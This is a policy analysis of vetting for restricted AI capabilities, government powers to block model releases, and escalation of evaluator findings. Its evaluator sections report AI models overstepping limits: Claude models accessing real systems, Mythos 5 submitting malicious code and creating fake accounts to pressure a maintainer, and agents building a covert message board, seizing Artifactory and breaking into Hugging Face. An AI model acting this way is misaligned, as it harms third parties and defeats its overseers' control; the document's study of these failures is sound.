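Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) specifies the proof required for the Red Team tier. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation for penetration testing or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a document or reference from recent work. Relying partly on other industries' accreditors and certifiers saves Anthropic from having to assess every firm entirely by itself, but it suits established firms better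 than new ones.

An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the identity documents of Anthropic's applicants, under rules that Anthropic sets (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). The developer decides on access in almost every case. The main exception is the Specialized tier, the most powerful one, where Anthropic reviews every applicant "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic explained in October that Glasswing members moved into this tier without needing new approval for current models. The tier therefore includes organisations that Anthropic picked before it existed.

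Access to biology capabilities has opened more slowly. In the summer, Fable still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, so it was of little use for professional drug research (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*). In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic announced the first participants in the access programme it was building with the US government, and life scientists can now apply.

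OpenAI offers biologists more than one route to access. Organisations can apply online for its general models or, separately, for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, in which select institutions with existing service agreements ask through their account representative. OpenAI considers these institutions' biosafety and security controls, and still blocks help with weapons after granting access.

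OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to pay for certain legal claims if their use breaks the rules. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, at its "sole discretion". Customers must also confirm that they have internal controls against rogue employees, including periodic reviews of who has access and "separation of duties for privileged roles".

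### How to unlock a capability carefully

Separation of duties is an old rule in information security that no single person may control every step of a sensitive process. Two-person approval is a stricter version, in which an action goes ahead only if two people agree to it. A company might use it for large payments or for access to its most important passwords. Both rules protect against employees who are dishonest or in a hurry.

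Suppose a regional water company wants three of its engineers to test its control systems with a model that can write exploits. Its request should name the engineers, the systems and the dates. An employee of the developer then checks that the company exists, that the engineers work there, and that whoever signed the request has authority over the systems. A second employee, who earns nothing from the sale, reads the evidence and approves or refuses the request.

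If the request is approved, only those three engineers get access, only to the functions they need, and only until a fixed date unless the company applies again. The developer logs what they do and stores the logs where the engineers cannot edit them. Someone checks the logs against the stated purpose, since permission to test pumps in one town doesn't cover an attack on a bank. If something looks wrong, the developer cuts access before investigating. The water company can then appeal to a person who had no part in the decision.

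The next table compares this procedure with what the companies document publicly about their cyber programmes. They may well do more in private.

| Step | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Documented | Documented |
| Identity and purpose check | Documented, with detailed evidence for higher tiers | Documented in outline |
| Approval by a second person | Not documented, though the US government helps to review the top tier | Not documented |
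| Narrow scope | Documented: tiers, user limits, separate approval for work on customers' systems | Documented: tiers, named workspaces, internal use only |
| Expiry | No end date for approvals | No end date for approvals |
| Logging | Documented: data retention, with some exemptions | Monitoring documented, with few details |
| Review | People review automated warnings; no schedule for rechecking users | No schedule for rechecking users |
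| Revocation | Documented | Documented |
| Appeal | Not in the current terms; applicants can reapply after seven days | Not documented; some users can reapply |

Both companies limit the scope of access well. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default even for approved customers, and customers with Red access need further approval to use its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. If an Anthropic customer exceeds its limit on users in the higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

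After the developer approves an organisation, one of the organisation's own administrators must assign the access to particular people, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes. This does not guarantee the missing second approval, because an administrator also submits the original application, and the same person can do both. Requiring a different administrator to assign the access would be an easy improvement.

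Anthropic's Defense tier currently allows software keys that last at most seven days, and from 15 December it will not allow them at all. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but the approval behind the key has no stated end date. Nothing in the published terms automatically triggers a new check if a tester leaves the security industry or a firm changes owners.

It has become less clear whether rejected applicants can appeal at Anthropic. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had an appeals section with a form, and said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. The current page has no such section and says rejected applicants can reapply after a week. Anthropic's page on identity checks still mentions reviewing appeals, so people who fail those checks may be able to appeal. At OpenAI, support staff cannot overturn a verification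 decision or explain the checks behind it (OpenAI).

A developer has reason to keep its checks secret, because a detailed explanation would teach an impostor what to fix. But it could tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed, such as proof of authority over the systems, without revealing how it detects forged documents.

### What vetting mistakes cost

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 100 of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate ones.

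$$100 \times 0.10 = 10 \text{ malicious users get in}$$

$$99{,}900 \times 0.05 = 4{,}995 \text{ legitimate users are shut out}$$

About one in 9,500 approved users is malicious. Among the 5,085 people refused, 90 are malicious, or less than 2%. Because so few refused people are malicious, a developer should not treat a refusal as grounds for closing someone's ordinary account.

Stricter vetting might stop 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 15% of the legitimate ones. Five malicious users would get in instead of ten, and 14,985 legitimate users would be refused instead of 4,995. About 2,000 more legitimate users would be refused for each extra malicious user stopped. This would be worth it if one malicious user could help to start an epidemic, but probably not if the tool only speeds up the analysis of known malware. The right level of strictness depends on the capability,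 which is a good argument for tiers.

Many of the people shut out defend systems that others rely on. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. If a hospital's security team can't use a model to confirm a vulnerability, the team may take longer to fix it, leaving more time for attackers, who can use other tools without waiting for approval.

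Letting people reapply is a poor substitute for an appeal. If everyone refused in the first example applied once more, and the second check made independent errors at the same rates, the number of legitimate users shut out would fall from 4,995 to about 250, but the number of malicious users admitted would rise from 10 to 19. After ten attempts each, about 65 of the 100 malicious users would have got in. Errors in real checks are not fully independent, since a forged document that fails once will probably fail again. An appeal still has an advantage because the reviewer considers the first decision together with the new evidence, so a persistent impostor doesn't start over with each attempt.

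Vetting also doesn't prevent criminals from stealing approved accounts later. If thieves took over one in 5,000 of the roughly 95,000 approved accounts each year, that would be 19 malicious users, more than the ten who lied on their applications. This is why OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key and Anthropic's higher tiers have rules on devices and background checks. But applicants "attest" to many of these controls, so the developer is partly taking their word for it.

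OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak users after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### The exemption that nobody reviewed

Anthropic's largest known unlocking of blocked capabilities happened without anyone applying for access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on the company's August risk report, that the filters against biological weapons did not run on any contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers, which helps train the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

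The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received a warning. The vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. These findings are reassuring, but they depend on one Claude model having found the conversations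 that mattered. Anthropic also said the discovery made it think similar unknown problems were more likely.

A few of the contractors also exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biology filters, while Anthropic was officially sharing that model with only a few dozen organisations. An outsider tipped off the company in April, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes.

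Even the strictest customer vetting would not have prevented any of this, because the contractors did not go through it. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. An inventory of every account, team and setting that bypasses a safeguard would have been more useful than another check on applicants.

An expiry date would also have helped. If the exemption had lapsed after three months, someone would have had to request it again and explain why 50,000 outsiders needed it. If usage was steady, about 36 million exchanges would have gone through unfiltered instead of 133 million. Expiry dates would also help with exemptions for a developer's own staff, who need unfiltered models for some of their work and are even less likely to fill in a form.

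### Evaluators with the safeguards off

Outside evaluators also get unfiltered models, which they need for capability tests. In the summer of 2026, some of these tests reached real computer systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations, and it later found a fourth. In the first three, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had left it open. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to the institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm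 resulted.

The evaluators in these cases had a legitimate purpose and would have passed any identity check, but the model went outside the permitted scope. Vetting users is therefore not enough once a model can act for hours without supervision, whether those users are evaluators or trusted customers.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had mostly relied on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests were over. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of conditions:

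- Tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator confirms this before each one. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes too far.
- Before the evaluation, the evaluator checks under close supervision whether the model can escape, and confirms that the tasks are possible. A model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round the limits.
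- The instructions state what the model may and may not touch. They tell it not to use the internet, rather than claiming that there is none.
- A monitor watches each test as it happens. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The third condition addresses the risk that a model told it is in a simulation will explain away signs that a system is real. But clear instructions are not enough. When the institute replayed its incident, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. The monitoring and the closed environment probably matter more.

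By the end of August, outside cyber evaluations had resumed under these conditions, which Anthropic says it also follows in its own tests. The conditions look sensible, and a public institute that unlocks a model needs them as much as a private firm does. But they give the company under evaluation another form of control over its evaluators. Anthropic decided when outside testing stopped, when it restarted and on what terms. Somebody had to act quickly after a break-in, but a developer that disliked an evaluator could use a safety rule to delay its work. That would be harder if all developers used the same conditions and an outside body settled disputes about whether an evaluator met them.

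Partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards pose a similar problem outside formal testing. Anthropic said in August that it was preparing separate practices for them. OpenAI was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them, but did not require it.

### Should developers choose the best-armed defenders?

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that selective access had made the two companies a new centre of power in the security industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If access lets a security firm find flaws that its competitors can't, the developer's decision on its application may determine which firm wins the next contract.

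The Stimson Center, a policy research institute, took the objection further, warning that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, leave other countries dependent on American decisions, and draw money and attention away from fixing weak systems. It cited an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Restricting the original would then do little to stop attackers, and organisations that had used the time to patch their software would be better off than those that had waited for access.

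Those few months can still be valuable because they give defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers do. The Stimson Center itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, and it warns mainly against restriction becoming permanent. That could happen without anyone intending it, since each new model creates a new gap between the best closed systems and the open ones.

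Developers can also point out that they have widened access. Anthropic went from about 50 chosen participants to a programme that individual researchers can apply to, and it aims to decide lowest-tier applications within two days. OpenAI says the purpose of Daybreak is to get advanced models to defenders everywhere. It also says that buying its services does not guarantee approval, which should keep large customers from paying to skip the checks if its staff follow the rule.

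Another reply is that defenders often need only the results. Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, uses Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in a customer's own code and returns a list of findings and suggested fixes. The customer never gives Mythos instructions directly, so the model is much harder to misuse. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put the model inside their products. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with approved partners, who keep the access to themselves and do the work for their customers (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*). A small hospital could benefit from a restricted model this way even if none of its employees would pass the vetting. Volunteers who maintain free software may also benefit from a fund through which Anthropic offers $35 million in credits for securing it.

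Security products built on restricted models are probably the best answer to the complaint that small defenders get left out, but they make the competition problem worse. Anthropic's Claude Security has run on Mythos since August. In October, Anthropic was working with chosen partners but not yet accepting applications from other companies that wanted to sell products built on access through its cyber programme. It now accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. Anthropic therefore both sells a security product and decides which competing products may use the same model. OpenAI, which markets Daybreak as a suite of security products, has the same conflict of interest.

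In October, Anthropic listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify for access, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but weighing them goes beyond business and resembles the judgements that governments make about arms exports. The list has since disappeared from the programme's main page. Anthropic could restore it, publish how many applicants it refuses for each reason and in which countries, and let an outside panel hear appeals. The company would still write its own criteria, but rejected applicants could find out whether it had applied them fairly.

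## When may a government block, delay or release a model?

In June 2026, the US government began deciding who could use Anthropic's strongest models. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using them, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. No American statute specifies when the government may stop an AI model's release. Officials relied on export law and on requests that companies could in theory refuse. The president had recently signed an order that disclaimed any licensing.

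### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a review of models that are very good at hacking. Several agencies develop secret tests and a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are over the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

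The 30 days therefore come before the first release to outside partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order doesn't limit that extra wait or set a deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. It deals only with hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help make a biological weapon would not be covered.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies companies any enforceable rights under the order, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if the government kept its model for 60 days instead of 30.

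The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money, and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after the signing, developers learned that the government had other ways to stop a model.

### The letter of 12 June

In a letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from accessing the company's Fable and Mythos models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide.

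The government has not published the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the department send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs an export licence for something that would not normally require one. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the letter reportedly also invoked controls on exports to foreign military intelligence.

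Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said they had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He did not describe any test that CAISI had run before the letter went out.

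The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, but officials told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

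If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere anything the ban kept from them. But officials may have worried less about this technique than about other gaps that Fable's filters might have, since Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind them. Anthropic accepted that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such attacks. That could justify a short hold while experts looked for worse gaps, but it does not explain why the department could not give the company its reasons in writing.

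### How the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had made "significant progress" and could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) found it unclear what the company had done to satisfy the government. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable, even though Fable had stronger safeguards. This makes some sense if officials cared mainly about how many people could use the underlying model, but they did not say so publicly.

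The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). This is a very vague standard for releasing a model.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was CAISI's view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable had to stay off the market for 19 days. The public has only Anthropic's summary of the finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the department followed its own testers' advice.

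The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the testing. Some of this continued existing work. It is not public whether any of these promises was a condition for lifting the ban.

Many observers suspected a different motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Other critics thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own model as too dangerous to release.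 The government has not published its reasons, so none of these explanations can be ruled out.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government next intervened in late June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The same article reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

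OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied but objected publicly, saying it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (OpenAI).

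CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company launched the model two days later. A White House official rejected that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

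The official may well have been legally right, since nobody has identified a law that required OpenAI to wait. But the denial also means that nobody in government has to take responsibility for the delay, and that a company has no official decision to appeal.

### Is this a licensing system?

The department's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreigner could use the models, and the company could not sell them globally until the department withdrew the requirement. It is less clear whether other developers now need permission too.

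In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount in practice to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and influences the release date, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the absence of rules. Without them, the administration could, for example, secretly make the Republican Party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats.

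This complaint also comes from outside the progressive movement. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. Third Way, a centrist group that wants compulsory vetting, describes a standing government veto as the status quo.

The best evidence for this view is Kessler's statement at the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. Kessler heads export controls, so a developer would be rash to treat the route as optional. Against it, OpenAI got its broad release within two weeks, and a company has more room to bargain over a request backed by a vague threat than over a licence.

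The administration finished the framework around the end of July but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot consult the rules to see when the government may block, delay or release a model. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

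Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government supplied on 30 October, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

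Some secrecy is justified, since details of a hacking test could help attackers or let a developer train a model to pass it. That argument does not obviously justify keeping secret how long a review may take or who makes the decision.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office comparable powers. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the Act, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

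Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally has a right to be heard first and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

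These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began, so the Commission did not have them when Mythos first caused alarm in the spring. It got access to that model through an agreement with Anthropic, which it confirmed on 1 June, according to PPC Land. The Commission does not appear to have announced any restriction or withdrawal under Article 93 yet, so it is unclear how quickly it would act or how much evidence the courts would demand.

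Under the EU system, developers generally do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. This suits risks that officials can correct later, such as poor documentation, but works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because officials cannot recall the copies. The US export letter would have had the same problem if Fable's weights had been downloadable. Fable could be taken offline in an evening only because it ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

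### What the proposals would change

Almost everyone involved says the United States needs a proper law. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The proposals differ on who would test models and what the government could stop.

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could stop or require |
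|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Outside evaluators, some of them inside the labs | Risky training; a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Release by a developer that does not take part in testing |
| Demis Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | An industry-funded standards body | Taking part would eventually become a condition of US release |
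| Federation of American Scientists memo, autumn 2026 | Federally funded research centres | Nothing new; it would change who tests under the June order |
| Conner's proposal, August 2026 | Not specified | A temporary restriction, with disclosure and court review |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, goes furthest into the development of models. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The wait addresses a danger that a power over releases would miss, because a developer can use a model for research for months without selling it. Amodei opposes a general pause.

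Somebody would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". METR could give only a wide range for how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and a developer and a regulator could easily pick different ends of that range. A 90-day wait is also longer than the average gap between a leading lab's releases, so a developer would have a strong reason to argue that its new model was only slightly better.

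A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. As introduced, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not release a system until they did. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a model with alarming results could apparently still be released.

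The Energy Department has secure laboratories and long experience with nuclear weapons, and it played no part in the June letter, but it would still answer to the same president. Like the other federal bills, this one lapses if the current Congress does not pass it.

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers with their funding and under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biology and deception. The White House was reportedly reviewing a similar proposal in July.

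Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at the NSA and the US standards institute, think such a body could work if it separates three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the safety requirements. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. A small group with security clearances could use intelligence about threats to suggest what to test for, but would not write the tests.

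OpenAI published its own framework before the summer interventions ended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the framework would make a strengthened CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. It would also turn several state laws, including the Illinois audit law, into federal law and then override the states.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering".

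The charge has some merit. Outside tests and risk assessments cost a company worth a trillion dollars relatively little, but could be a serious burden for a newcomer. The largest developers also employ many of the people who understand the tests, so they would have much influence over how the government wrote them. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which makes the charge more plausible, because an agreement among the leading firms to go more slowly would benefit them if it also slowed everyone behind them.

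The main reply is that Amodei's rules would apply to frontier labs, so they would first affect Anthropic and its closest rivals. A startup would not need permission to train an ordinary model. Anthropic could also lose far more from having its training blocked than it would gain from paperwork that burdens its competitors. This reply depends on where the law sets the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computing, the rules would gradually cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper.

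The present system is also open to capture. Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the June letter, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells its own models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but denied that the decision was "based on a phone call". The researchers may well have acted responsibly, but a company's contacts with officials would matter much less if there were a published threshold.

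### Should the agency that tests also decide?

Testers understand their own results best. If Anthropic's account of what happened in June is correct, officials treated one narrow trick as a failure of the whole safeguard system, a mistake experienced testers would have been less likely to make. A single agency that both tests and decides can also act faster, which matters when a review is limited to 30 days and competent staff are scarce. The EU has largely accepted this argument, since the Commission both evaluates a model, through its AI Office, and decides whether to withdraw it.

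But an agency that both tests models and makes the final decision has nobody to correct it. Under the executive order, the NSA takes part in the secret tests and also has the final say. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a memo that criticises this arrangement because no outside expert could catch an error in either direction. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, so it may have its own uses for the abilities it is assessing.

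Officials have different incentives from company executives. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a month's delay would remove this risk but cost users $300 million. On average the delay prevents $100 million of damage, which is less than it costs, so releasing the model now is better for society. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but not for the delay might still delay it. An executive who answers for lost sales tends to make the opposite mistake and release a model that should be delayed.

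Political pressure is a greater danger because it need not reflect an honest view of the risk. Even if the testers told the truth, a government that dislikes a developer could order one more test, keep the result secret and let the company's customers move to a rival.

On paper, the Commerce Department had separated testing from deciding. CAISI did the assessments, and Lutnick and the export bureau made the decisions. This gave Anthropic little protection, because CAISI and the bureau both answered to Lutnick and the department published nothing showing what the testers had advised. The separation has since weakened. According to an Associated Press report carried in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its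 research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people quoted in the report hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence, but that closeness will also make unwelcome findings harder to deliver.

### Checks on the power to block

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but asks that they do it by known rules. Export law offers a precedent. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. AI has no measure as simple as key length, and developers might aim just below any published score, but the government could at least publish which kinds of ability trigger a review.

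The Federation's memo proposes that the US standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These would be based on what an organisation does, so that both a small water company and a large software firm could qualify. Without such criteria, the government is in effect choosing which companies get a commercial advantage.

Written reasons would have helped most in June. If the department had told Anthropic which behaviour worried it, the company could have tested other models for it within days and replied with evidence. The department could have sent the sensitive parts only to the company and published a short version. Having to justify a block in writing also makes officials consider why they are not blocking other models with the same weakness.

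A deadline would limit the harm from a bad decision. For example, a law could let the government block a model for ten days in an emergency, after which the order would lapse unless officials gave reasons and renewed it. Under that rule, the department would have had to justify its order by 22 June, four days before it allowed even partial access to Mythos. A fixed period could be too short for a difficult test, so the law would need to allow extensions, perhaps with a judge's approval.

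Courts may offer little protection against a government that abuses this power. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the main law under which American companies challenge federal agencies. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that is harder to prove. An ordinary lawsuit could also outlast the model's commercial life. A right of appeal would need a fast hearing before a judge who can see classified evidence in private and suspend the order while the case continues.

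To address the NSA's double role, the memo proposes a separate adviser. Research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would test each model against the secret benchmarks. They would report whether the model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined, and the NSA's director would still decide. The memo estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. The federal government already buys cloud computing in a similar way. Outside assessors examine the security, and officials accept or refuse the risk.

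These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, which removes one source of bias. But the Pentagon sponsors the ones the memo refers to and is in a legal fight with Anthropic, so those centres may not be independent of the government. Publishing a centre's one-line conclusion next to the final decision would show when officials had blocked a model that their own experts thought was below the threshold, without revealing anything about the tests.

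## What happens when an evaluator finds something serious?

Most findings can wait for the evaluator's report. But if an evaluator finds that agents in a live training run are switching off their own monitoring, someone with authority over that run has to hear about it the same day. Escalation means passing a serious or disputed finding to someone with more authority, by a set route and within a set time.

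### Warnings that stopped halfway

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a finding can get lost inside a company. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. The agents had made the board inside Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages and was one of the few they could reach from their closed test environments. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

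A week later, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it and closed the gaps they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The agents rebuilt the board on 8 July and were getting into Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after another alert.

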